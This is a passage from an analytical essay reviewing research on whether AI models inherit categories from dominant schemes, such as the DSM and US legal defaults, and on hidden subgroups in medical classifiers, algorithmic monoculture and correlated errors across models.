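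A general model's training data therefore probably contains few key numbers, but it does contain a great deal of prose by people who used them. This doesn't show how any model groups cases. Finding that out would require comparing the model's groupings with the key numbers, especially where West and other publishers classify cases differently.

### Models know the psychiatric manual

Psychiatry also has a dominant scheme, the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). It lists criteria for each disorder and groups the disorders into chapters. The fifth edition, DSM-5, appeared in 2013.

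Models can describe this scheme and partly apply it. *MentalBench* (2026) tests them on 24,750 invented cases. Its developers, working with a psychiatrist, turned the DSM-5 criteria for 23 disorders into a network of rules, and language models used it to write the cases. One rule separates schizoaffective disorder from major depression by whether the psychotic symptoms continued on their own for at least two weeks. A case that omits this detail has two correct answers instead of one.

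The models did well on straightforward questions about the criteria. They did worse when patients described their case in everyday language, and when disorders overlapped they often failed to recognise whether the evidence was consistent with one diagnosis or several. Since answers are graded against the DSM, a good score supports only the weak claim, that a model can use the scheme when asked. A poor score is hard to interpret, because the model may group disorders differently from the DSM or may apply the DSM carelessly.

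### Comparing two lists of distances

In *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, Zhu, Duan and Li (2026) tried to examine the grouping directly, without asking a model for a diagnosis. They took posts from 28 Reddit communities. Seventeen were about mental health, such as r/depression and r/adhd, and eleven were about other topics, such as r/jokes and r/legaladvice. They ran the posts through the 0.6-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-Embedding, a model that turns a text into a single list of numbers.

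Their method, representational similarity analysis, comes down to comparing two lists of distances. They average the numbers for all the posts in a community, so that each community has one position, and measure the distance between every two positions. For the 17 mental-health communities this gives 136 distances. They then need 136 distances from a source outside the model. For this they used a table that marks which of 14 symptoms are characteristic of each community, and defined the distance between two communities as

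$$d=1-\frac{\text{number of symptoms that both have}}{\text{number of symptoms that at least one has}}.$$

In the table, r/depression has nine symptoms and r/anxiety has five. They share four (irritability, bad sleep, fatigue and poor concentration), and ten appear in at least one of the two subreddits, so the distance is 0.6.

Finally, they rank both lists from the closest pair to the farthest and correlate the ranks. A score of 1 means the pairs are in the same order for the model and the table, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Only the order counts, so the two kinds of distance can have different units.

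They did all this twice, before and after fine-tuning the models to identify which community a post came from.

| Communities compared | 0.6B, before | 0.6B, after | 4B, before | 4B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 17 on mental health | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| All 28 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| All 28, allowing for the split between mental health and other subjects | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

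The middle row has the highest scores but is the least informative. The table lists no symptoms for r/jokes and the other ten outside communities, so a model that can only tell mental health from other subjects will still agree with it fairly well. That two-way split alone has a correlation of 0.71 with the table, about the same as the smaller model before fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues rightly treat the result for the 17 mental-health communities as their main one.

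A score of 0.54 is moderate, but it comes from a model that nobody had trained on the table. The rise after fine-tuning is more interesting because the labels identified only each post's community, not which communities were alike. Learning to tell communities apart still brought the model's distances closer to the table's, so the writing in these communities must contain a good deal of information about how their symptoms overlap.

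Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the match could come from something other than symptoms. Controlling for emotional tone made almost no difference, and controlling for writing style made little. Controlling for the mix of topics made the most difference, cutting the smaller model's score before fine-tuning from about 0.70 to 0.42. These checks seem to start from the scores for all 28 communities, so part of the remaining match may reflect the difference between mental health communities and the others. But controlling for topics may also remove some of the match that does come from symptoms, because people who sleep badly write about sleep.

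Both models belong to the same family, and models from other families may differ. *A multi-layer similarity approach for analyzing ADHD symptomology and assessment methods* compared two models' rankings of how closely the DSM-5 symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) resemble each other. The rankings correlated at only 0.54 for the symptoms of inattention and 0.63 for those of hyperactivity and impulsivity.

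### The symptom table and the DSM's chapters

The table behind these scores draws on more than the DSM, so the scores don't directly measure how closely a model follows the DSM. Two annotators filled in the table, one with a background in clinical psychology and the other in computational linguistics. They marked a symptom as present if the community's own description or rules mentioned it, if DSM-5 listed it for the disorder in question, or if a research framework that cuts across diagnoses treated it as defining. They agreed on 94% of the entries, and a third person settled the rest.

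The DSM supplied many of the entries but not the grouping, which can differ widely from the DSM's own. The distances below follow from the published entries.

| Pair of communities | Symptoms shared | Symptoms in at least one | Distance in the table | DSM-5 chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression and bipolar disorder | 8 | 9 | 0.11 | Different |
| Anxiety and ADHD | 4 | 5 | 0.20 | Different |
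| Anxiety and social anxiety | 3 | 6 | 0.50 | Same |
| Autism and ADHD | 0 | 5 | 1.00 | Same |

In these four pairs, the table puts disorders from different chapters close together and disorders from the same chapter far apart, so a model that followed the DSM's chapters faithfully would get all four in the wrong order. These pairs are extreme examples, however, and addiction and alcoholism, which share a chapter, have identical entries.

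The cause is partly the choice of symptoms. The 14 don't include elevated mood or hallucinations, which psychiatrists rely on to tell bipolar disorder and schizophrenia from depression. A model that used those symptoms to separate the disorders clearly would score lower for doing so. The measure has the same kind of fault as a chatbot that treats a dog as goods.

### Does the agreement come from the manual or from patients?

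Even if a better table showed that a model's distances matched the DSM's grouping almost perfectly, the model might not have inherited that grouping from the manual. People with depression tend to sleep badly and lose interest in things, and they write about it. The psychiatrists who compiled the manual observed patients like them, so the model and the manual could agree because both reflect the same illness.

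But the patients may also have learned to describe themselves in the manual's terms, from a doctor or from one another. Most of the mental-health communities are named after a diagnosis, so the scheme had influenced who posted where before anyone collected the posts. And the model's pretraining text very probably included plenty of psychiatry written in DSM terms. Any of these, alone or combined, would produce a high score. Zhu and colleagues claim only a partial match with an expert-informed reference, which is about as much as the method can support.

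Comparing models with a rival scheme is of limited help. The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) groups symptoms by how they statistically occur together, whereas the DSM relies on committees. *Uncovering psychopathology structure in the naturalistic language of online mental health communities* points out that HiTOP's data come from standard symptom criteria and fixed survey questions, so it "may just reflect the structure of available measures". The study used 87,007 Reddit posts to get more natural language, but each of its 27 communities is also devoted to a particular diagnosis or trait.

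Geneticists can estimate how far two disorders share genetic influences, which provides a comparison less dependent on text. *Encoding of pretrained large language models mirrors the genetic architectures* compared these estimates with embeddings for six major disorders. Embeddings of the disorders' names accounted for up to 29% of the variation in the genetic estimates, while embeddings of the main DSM-5 criteria accounted for hardly any. The study suggests that ordinary discourse is a better guide than the diagnostic descriptions to which conditions occur together.

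This is some, though not strong, evidence that what a model associates with "schizophrenia" comes from much more than the manual's definition. Six disorders make only 15 pairs, and the best result was 29%. The disorder names are also DSM headings, and geneticists generally recruit patients by diagnosis, so this benchmark also depends partly on the manual.

Measurements of patients could also help, by showing how much of the DSM's grouping exists in their symptoms. *Modeling psychopathology in high-dimensional vector space*, a study without language models, placed American adolescents in a space according to their symptoms. The average distance between two adolescents in the same DSM-5 category was 8.5, against 8.8 for two in different categories. HiTOP categories separated them no better, with average distances of 8.7 and 8.9. If symptoms are this mixed in people, a model that sorts them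 into clearly separate disorders is more likely to have learned the separation from what people write about diagnoses.

Zhu and colleagues' results can't settle whether models do this, because they compared averages. The average post in r/depression can differ reliably from the average post in r/anxiety even if individual posts overlap almost completely, just as the average man is taller than the average woman although many women are taller than many men. Settling the question would require comparing individual posts with individual patients and allowing for patients who meet the criteria for several disorders at once.

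### Does a symptom spread to its neighbours?

Distances between representations are also only indirect evidence for the strong claim, that a model generalises by a scheme without being asked to. *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that comes closer to testing this claim directly. It used twelve open models and covered twelve symptoms of depression and mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy. For each symptom, the researchers found a direction in the model's internal state. Pushing the state along the "guilt" direction, for example, made the model write guiltier text.

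The experimenters then asked each model the same 30 questions about the symptoms for 50 rounds. When the model answered a question, it had access to its previous answers to the other 29, but not to its previous answer to that question. During the first 25 rounds, the experimenters pushed a single symptom. Pushing one symptom of depression also activated the others, and the symptoms of mania likewise activated each other. Activation spread less between the two groups. Much of the activation persisted after the pushing stopped. This resembles property induction because a change to one item carried over to the items that the model treats as related.

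The two groups are less surprising than they look, because Lee and colleagues chose the symptoms as six pairs of opposites, such as low self-esteem and grandiosity, or guilt and lack of remorse. A character in a novel who feels guilty will probably also have low self-esteem, and a model could learn this from novels. Lee and colleagues consider this explanation, which they call semantic coherence. They reply that it can't explain why several active symptoms together were harder to suppress than a single one when they told the models to answer normally, although most of the models with fewer than 4 billion parameters showed the opposite. Even if they are right about that result, it doesn't explain where the two groups came from. The groups also don't match the DSM's headings especially well, since a diagnosis of bipolar disorder can cover both mania and depression.

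Some researchers already want to use models to improve psychiatric questionnaires. *Rethinking psychometrics through LLMs* found that embeddings of the 42 items in a questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress predicted much of the pattern in people's scores, with a correlation of up to 0.77. The University of Cologne's *Artificial intelligence can improve psychiatric diagnosis* describes a study of three models that could help remove redundant questions from such questionnaires, and suggests that models could contribute to new concepts of mental disorder.

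Using a model to remove redundant questions seems sensible, since questions that mean the same thing will get similar answers, and models are good at detecting such questions. Using a model to suggest new concepts of disorder is riskier. If its grouping of symptoms comes largely from text in which people already used the DSM's categories, its suggestions will tend to match those categories, and psychiatrists may mistake this for independent support.

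## What do models miss when the dominant scheme leaves it out?

A blind spot is a distinction or case that a model handles badly because its categories don't mark it. One cause is a default, where the model fills in something the user left out, such as the country, without mentioning it. Another is training labels so broad that they hide a small group of cases. A model may also have learned a different way of dividing a subject but mention it only when asked. There is good evidence for the first two causes and much thinner evidence for the third.

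### Whose law does a chatbot assume?

The answer to a question about "unemployment insurance and its coverage" depends on the country, which the question doesn't name. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave 60 short prompts of this kind, in English and in Mandarin Chinese, to four models from American companies and three from Chinese ones. They ran each prompt once with no instruction, once with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and once with an instruction to give a single best answer. For each of the 2,520 answers, an annotator who couldn't see which model had written it recorded whose rules it assumed.

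When the models had to give one answer, 74.5% of the English answers were based on US rules and 53.3% of the Chinese answers were based on China's. All seven models showed this pattern. In English, the Chinese companies' models applied US rules 81% of the time, compared with 70% for the American companies' models.

Requiring a single answer is artificial, and it affected the two languages very differently. Without that requirement, about 24% of the English answers assumed US rules and about 51% of the Chinese answers assumed China's. So the models often defaulted to China's rules in Chinese even when they didn't have to choose a country, whereas in English they mostly compared several countries or kept to generalities. The 74.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often an English speaker gets an American answer to an ordinary question.

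The Chinese default is also a more reasonable guess than it looks, because the prompts are in simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. The people at risk are those whose language doesn't match their country, such as a Chinese speaker working in Germany.

Wang and Suresh can't tell where the defaults come from. One possible source is co-occurrence, since "income tax" probably appears near American agencies more often than near other countries' agencies in English web text. Other possible sources are the human ratings used in post-training and instructions that companies add but users don't see.

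The figure is lower for real questions. In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected English questions that people had put to chatbots, and used another model to check the answers of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6. About 9% of the answers took an American perspective that the question didn't call for. Many of the questions, such as which foods are high in protein, hardly depend on the country, so the rate is presumably higher among questions that do. Web search didn't lower the rate overall, which was 13% with search switched on.

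### American answers in other languages

Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, looked for American defaults outside English. They translated 44 questions, such as "What is the emergency phone number?", into 12 languages and collected the correct answers for 49 places. For each language other than English, their measure of bias is

$$B_{\mathrm{US}}=P_{\mathrm{obs}}-P_{\mathrm{exp}}.$$

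$P_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the share of questions for which the model's reply includes the US answer. $P_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is how often the US answer would have been right, averaged over the places where people speak the language. Subtracting $P_{\mathrm{exp}}$ accounts for cases where the US answer is also the local one. For example, the dataset gives the legal drinking age as 21 in both Indonesia and the United States, so a model that replies "21" in Indonesian has shown no bias.

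Across 32 models, the US answer appeared in 50% of replies, compared with an expected 26%, which gives an average bias of 0.24. Bias in individual models ranged from about zero (Falcon 3) to 0.42 (Grok 4).

The measure counts any reply that contains the US answer, even in a list, so it doesn't show that models gave foreigners American facts instead of local ones half the time. One model, asked in Korean for a country's dialling code, listed Korea's, then the one for the US and Canada, then Japan's. Replies like this, which add an unneeded American answer to a correct local one, made up 17.5% of the total. In 8.7%, the model preferred an answer that suits the US and some of the language's other countries, such as giving 911 as the emergency number in Spanish, which is right for Mexico but not for Spain. Only 6.5% of replies replaced the local answer with the American one. In one of these,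 a model asked in French when "the constitution" was signed gave 17 September 1787.

Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning raised the American bias in every model family they compared. Tuned models also listed more answers per question, and the two increases were strongly correlated (0.95). Part of the rise in bias comes from these longer lists, which have more room for an American answer. But the extra answers also came disproportionately from the United States.

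Small countries were also underrepresented within a language. Honduras and Bolivia appeared less often than expected from their share of the Spanish answers, as did Haiti and Mali in French.

### Would it help to name the country?

When the user names a country, the model doesn't have to assume one, but it may still know little about that country's law. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) took 100 requests for legal advice from Reddit, rewrote them so that they could have come from anywhere, and told three models that the events took place in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. The models had to cite a law and summarise it, and two qualified lawyers checked the summaries against the text of the law. The error rate was 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney.

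Some of these errors were small, such as a reference that was one subsection off. Excluding them, the rates were 24%, 37% and 46%, which widens the gap between the cities. The models date from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Current ones surely make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't mean the gap has closed.

The most likely cause is a shortage of text. The models cited Australia's Fair Work Act, which applies nationwide, 33 times and got it wrong 39% of the time. They cited New South Wales's Residential Tenancies Act, which applies only in that state, 32 times and never summarised it accurately. More text about the state's tenancy law would probably help, so the problem is more a lack of data than the categories.

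How a place organizes its law might also matter. The Los Angeles answers cited 37 different laws and the London ones 78, because California puts most of its family law in one Family Code, while an answer for London may need the Children Act, the Child Support Act or the Matrimonial Causes Act. A single code may be easier for a model to learn. Curran and colleagues noticed the difference but didn't test whether it affects accuracy.

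### A default country and an inherited partition

Categories inherited from training data can mislead a model even when the user has supplied every fact, because they shape which things the model treats as belonging together. Assuming a default country is a different problem, in which the model guesses at a missing fact.

Suppose the man with the mangy dog lives in Munich and the chatbot gives him California's rules. He can fix this by typing "Munich". The chatbot might then apply German law and get the deadline right, but still treat the dog purely as goods. Under the German Civil Code, animals are not things, although most of the rules for things apply to them. A model that gets every German deadline right can still miss that distinction, even when the user names the city.

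San Martín (2025) argues in *Toward human-centered AI-assisted terminology work* that because English dominates the training data, models may apply Anglo-American systems of concepts to languages that divide a specialised field differently. A terminologist who asks for the French equivalent of an English legal term could then get good French words for an English category. This is plausible, but San Martín doesn't measure it.

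Wang and Suresh can't settle the matter either, because their annotators recorded only which country an answer assumed, not how it divided the subject. Mor-Lan and colleagues offer slightly more useful evidence. They repeated their questions with the place named in the prompt, so the models didn't have to assume one. American answers made up a larger share of the remaining errors in more accurate models (a correlation of 0.64 among models that got more than 70% right). The tendency to give American answers is therefore more than a guess about where the user lives. However, these errors concerned single facts, such as a currency, and a model can get a currency wrong without grouping anything wrongly.

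### Patients hidden inside a label

Medical imaging provides the clearest evidence that a broad category can hide a group. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subgroups within a labelled class that can affect a model's performance and the patients who depend on it. "Lung cancer", for example, covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan. A model can do well on the label overall but badly on one kind of tumour.

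Their most worrying case is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. They tested an existing model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, each labelled for 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors commonly insert to treat the condition. The researchers then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether it had a drain.

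AUC is the chance that a model rates a random image with the condition above a random image without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for lungs with a drain and 0.77 for lungs without one. Four in five of the collapsed lungs had a drain.

The model had apparently learned, in part, to recognise the drain used to treat a collapsed lung. A collapsed lung is usually harmless once it has a drain, but it can kill if untreated. So the model was worst at finding the patients in most danger, and the overall score could not have shown this.

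A short calculation shows why a broad label does so little to prevent this. During training, a classifier pays a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. The probability of a subtype is the probability of the class times the probability of the subtype within the class, so

$$-\ln p(\text{subtype})=-\ln p(\text{class})-\ln p(\text{subtype}\mid\text{class}).$$

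Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to a lung having collapsed and, if it has, only a 10% probability to the collapse being untreated. The lung has in fact collapsed and is untreated. If the label is "collapsed lung", the penalty is $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.1. If the label is "untreated collapsed lung", the penalty is $-\ln 0.09$, or about 2.4. The difference is an extra term that penalizes the error about treatment, and under the broad label nothing in training corrects that error. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) derives this split for any number of subtypes, and argues that the extra term can also make a model better at the broad task, especially when there are few training examples.

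The broad label is only part of the explanation, since training still penalizes the model for every untreated collapsed lung it classifies as healthy. But drains are easy to see and most collapsed lungs in the data had one, so a model could identify most of the collapsed lungs by detecting drains.

### A type that never gets its own label

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Arbor*, study a more extreme case. Suppose someone merges two collections of bird photographs, one labelled by species and the other labelled only "bird". Warblers occur only in the second, so no photograph is labelled "warbler". A classifier trained in the usual way will assign warblers to a species it has a label for, such as sparrows, because the usual method assumes that every species is equally likely to get only the broad label.

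Mohammad and Younis built a method that models how labels become broad. They tested it on images of cars, birds and aircraft, with 90% of the labels broad. It placed 76 to 85% of the images of never-labelled types in the correct broad class, more than the existing methods they compared it with.

West's editors do something similar when they file the first cases about a new kind of injury under old headings. A program trained on those headings would probably file the next such case the same way, and nothing in its output would indicate that the case was new. Nobody has tested this on headnotes, but it would be fairly easy to do.

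### Can the usual categories find the hidden group?

Regulators and guidelines increasingly call for developers to report how well a medical model works for different groups of patients, usually by sex, age or race. This helps only if those are the groups on which the model's performance depends. As *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out, clinically important failures don't always correspond to the information developers have.

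In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) compared the recorded groups with groups found by software. They trained a model to detect enlarged hearts in a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays, then clustered the test images using that model's predictions and features extracted by a second, non-medical model. Sensitivity, the share of enlarged hearts that the model catches, was only 0.47 overall. It ranged from 0.39 to 0.60 across 17 recorded groups and from 0.10 to 0.98 across the 15 discovered groups.

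The group at 0.10 consisted mainly of heavy men. The model missed nine in ten of the abnormal hearts in this group, but its accuracy was still 0.89 because most of the group had normal hearts.

Part of this wider range comes from the method. If software groups images partly by the model's own predictions, one group will contain mostly images that the model classified as showing an enlarged heart, and sensitivity there will be high almost by definition. This happened in the group with a sensitivity of 0.98, where the model also classified nearly every normal heart as enlarged. AUC is less affected because it depends on how the model ranks the images within a group. The worst discovered group had an AUC of 0.67, against 0.82 for the worst recorded one, so the software did find a weakness that did not show up in the recorded groups.

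How the image was taken, and whether it showed devices such as tubes, explained more of the discovered groups than the patients' sex or race did. Some groups had no explanation. Two of these looked much the same in the records, yet the model detected 39% of the enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. An auditor who used only the recorded categories would miss that difference.

These classifiers learned from a fixed list of labels, which a chatbot doesn't do in pretraining, so the results apply most directly to specialised tools, such as a program trained to assign key numbers. If most of the warranty cases in its training data were about cars and appliances, the program could score well on warranty cases overall and still do badly on those about animals.

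### The tree without roots

Chatbots learn from text that contains many ways of dividing the world into categories, so a model may leave an alternative out of its answer even though it could have produced it. Haghighi and colleagues illustrated this by asking GPT-4o for a picture of a tree, first plainly, then as someone from Iran, then in Persian. They kept getting a lone trunk with symmetrical branches. They suggest that a different assumption about the world can change the picture, and their last prompt began with one: "everything in the world is connected".

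They also asked four chatbots 14 questions: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Bard. When asked what a human is, GPT-4 and Bard gave biological, philosophical and other definitions, but each definition started from a separate individual. Bard described people as interconnected beings only after being told to consider non-Western views. In general, the chatbots gave alternatives to their first answer only when asked.

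The chatbots' lists were also divided unevenly. They usually gave Western schools of thought separate entries, with no "Western" heading, but often put everything else under broad headings such as "Indigenous ontologies" or "African ontologies". As with the photographs labelled only "bird", one part of the field has detailed labels and the rest has only broad ones.

Haghighi and colleagues conclude that adding more varied data won't be enough, because the variety is already there but stays hidden. They call the possible damage "ontological harm", meaning the lasting effects of systems that narrow what people can think, talk about or regard as possible. Dabney worried similarly about "unthinkable thoughts", but in this case the thought is available to anyone who already knows to ask for it.

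The evidence for this is slight. The researchers call their work exploratory, asked each question once, and chose the questions they felt were most revealing, so they can't say how often chatbots leave alternatives out. They didn't measure harm to users. They also didn't compare the chatbots with people, many of whom would leave out the roots if asked to draw a tree. Google retired the name Bard in early 2024, and the other models are long out of date too.

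Newer models give alternatives without being asked, at least on factual questions. The tuned models that Mor-Lan and colleagues tested often gave several answers when one would have been enough. But the added answer was so often the American one that a user could get a longer list that still lacked the answer for Honduras. If this holds for concepts as well as facts, training a model to offer more options will mostly produce options that are already common.

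### When is an omission a fault?

An obvious objection is that every useful scheme leaves things out, and that a tree drawn with its roots, fungi and spiritual meaning would be a poor illustration for most purposes. Leaving things out can even make a model more like us. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compared image models trained on between 2 and 64 broad classes with models trained on the usual 1,000 categories. The coarsely trained models matched human behaviour better, and they did so even with about 1% of the images. (The broad classes came from CLIP, a model that learned from pictures with captions, so some human sense of what is alike may have been built into them.)

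The objection is right that an omission is a fault only relative to a purpose, as with the software for drug interactions. Similarly, how much a large gap in performance matters depends on what a doctor would do with the missing information. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested a model that sorts X-rays of limbs into normal and abnormal. Its AUC was 0.91 overall but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, about as bad as the 0.77 for untreated collapsed lungs. They doubt that the joint disease result matters much in practice, because the condition is rarely urgent or unexpected. For the collapsed lungs, a similar score could lead to deaths.

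Haghighi and colleagues criticise *Generative Agents*, a simulated town of 25 characters, because its memory system rates breakfast as unimportant and a breakup as important. Those ratings seem fine for a story about a small town, but a study of people with diabetes would lose its most useful data.

It also matters whether the person relying on the answer can tell that something is missing. When an answer covers only US law, a reader in Munich will see the problem at once if it opens with "under US law", but will have no reason to doubt it if it gives a deadline without naming the country.

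Mentioning a distinction has a cost too, since readers have limited patience. Roughly, a distinction is worth raising if

$$q\,h>c,$$

where $q$ is the chance that it applies to this user, $h$ is the harm if it applies and nobody mentions it, and $c$ is the cost of mentioning it. Suppose that one mangy dog in twenty needs a vet within days, and that a delay adds $400 to the bill. The expected loss from silence is $20, which is a lot to pay for saving the reader one sentence. With the roots of a tree, $h$ is close to zero for a birthday card and large for somebody about to dig a trench beside an old oak.

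A model can make this comparison only for distinctions it represents. If it doesn't separate goods that can suffer from goods that can't, it has no way to estimate $q$ or $h$ for the dog, and someone else must notice that the question came up.

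## Do different models end up with the same categories?

If a chatbot treats the mangy dog purely as goods, the buyer could ask a second chatbot. This helps only if the second model divides the subject differently, and most research on model similarity doesn't measure how models divide a subject.

Two models can agree in their answers (both tell the man to ask for his money back), in their errors (both give the same wrong deadline), or in their internal groupings (both represent the sick dog as closer to a toaster than to a dog that bites). None of these guarantees the others. Two good models will give many of the same answers because both are right, and two models with identical groupings can give different advice if one is biased towards sellers.

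### How a better shared tool can make everyone worse off

Algorithmic monoculture is a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. People usually worry that a single failure could affect all of them at once, as one disease can ruin the harvest of a country that grows only one crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without such a failure.

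In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can have its own recruiter rank the candidates or buy a ranking from a vendor who sells the same one to everybody. The vendor's ranking is more accurate. But if both firms buy it, the firm that chooses second gets the second name on a list whose mistakes have already affected the first choice, whereas its own recruiter would have ranked the candidates independently.

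In an invented example, three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by 2 for a recruiter and by 2.2 for the algorithm. A recruiter then ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

| | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
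|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.282 | 1.239 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. So both use it, and both end up with 1.239 instead of the 1.241 they had before.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen at any level of recruiter accuracy if two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. The firm that chooses second must also do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking.

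The loss in the example is tiny. The examples in the paper that proves the theorem include one with an equally tiny loss and one with a loss of about 4%. The paper also describes a standard ranking model in which sharing makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a hiring market where firms take advice, and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there. The theorem is therefore a reason to check for this harm, but not to assume it is large.

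Averages can also hide what happens to particular people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure how often every system fails the same person:

$$H=\frac{\text{share of people whom every system fails}}{\text{product of the systems' failure rates}}.$$

If two systems each fail 10% of people independently, they will both fail 1%. If they actually both fail 5%, then $H$ is 5.

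Bommasani and colleagues expected $H$ to rise when systems share components, such as training data. To test this, they trained models on credit and census records for different tasks, such as predicting employment and health insurance. The models learned either from the same people's records or from records of different people in the same source. Sharing the records generally raised $H$, although the error rates hardly changed. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit by race could miss it.

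Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, gave mixed results. In tests on photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch made errors on the same people more often than models built on a shared foundation model. The researchers suspect that the foundation model's much broader data kept the models built on it from learning the quirks of the celebrity photographs. If so, two legal tools trained separately on the same small set of headnotes could be more alike than two built on the same foundation model.

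### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance if models picked randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

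Models from the same company agreed more on both leaderboards. On the second, where information on architecture was available, models with the same architecture also agreed more. More accurate models were also more likely to make the same mistakes, even after allowing for company and architecture. So buying two of the best models from different companies is less of a safeguard against errors than it seems.

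Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are tempting, and students choose them too. Any large test probably also has a few questions with the wrong answer marked as correct. Good models will be marked wrong together on those because they all choose the right answer, which could explain part of the link with accuracy.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job description, then simulated a market in which each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got none. But all the firms were filling the same job, and some applicants presumably weren't suited to it, so sensible human recruiters would also all have rejected some of the same people.

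### Oak, hammer, serendipity

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence on open questions, where many answers are acceptable, in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 100 such questions to more than 70 models and report detailed results for 25 of the models, with 50 answers per model to each question. They then measured how similar the answers' embeddings were, with 1 as the highest score. Answers from two different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average, while answers to unrelated questions scored 0.1 to 0.2. Two models from different companies both began phrases in an advertisement with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

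Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same question share a subject. They found that answers to the same question typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas. The lower end of the range for different models is barely above that. Some of the effect survives, since the original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs expressing different ideas. But each original pair came from a single model, so these pairs are better evidence that models repeat themselves than that they resemble each other.

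Jiang and colleagues' main example was a set of metaphors about time that formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of the original answers, 90% compared time to a river and only 3% used weaving, so there was one big cluster plus many rare ideas. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be giving the usual human answer.

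Two studies from 2026 compare models with people. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) used 390 questions in 13 languages. About three volunteers had already answered each question. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people, and the models were more alike in every language except Basque. However, the models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', and the paper tested the effect of length only on how much each model repeats itself.

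*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids embeddings by asking models for one-word answers. Parikh gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for a tree, and "hammer" made up 95% of the answers for a tool. When the models could pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

Among American undergraduates around 2004, 31% named oak first when asked to list trees. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of 20 categories. The biggest exception was countries, where 66% of the students named the United States and the models almost never did. When models didn't give the most common answer, they still tended to give the same alternative. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

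How similar models appear also depends on the measure. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied 25 measures to 18 models and found that they said similar things in different words. The paper also compared five families of open models released between 2024 and 2026. Different models moved 10% closer together when measured by embeddings of whole answers, but about 10% further apart when the answers were matched sentence by sentence, a method that agrees better with human judgments of meaning.

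These studies show that models tend to give many of the same answers, but this doesn't establish that they have the same categories. For example, two models can both name the oak when asked for a tree but differ on whether to classify a palm as one.

### Do models converge on one map of the world?

Measurements of internal groupings bear more directly on whether models inherit categories. The Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, holds that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality" (quoted in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, 2026), even when they learn from different kinds of data. The reasoning is that photographs and sentences record the same events, so a model that becomes good enough at predicting either should learn which events tend to occur together. In the ideal case, the inner product of two events'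 representations would be their pointwise mutual information, as is roughly true for words in word2vec.

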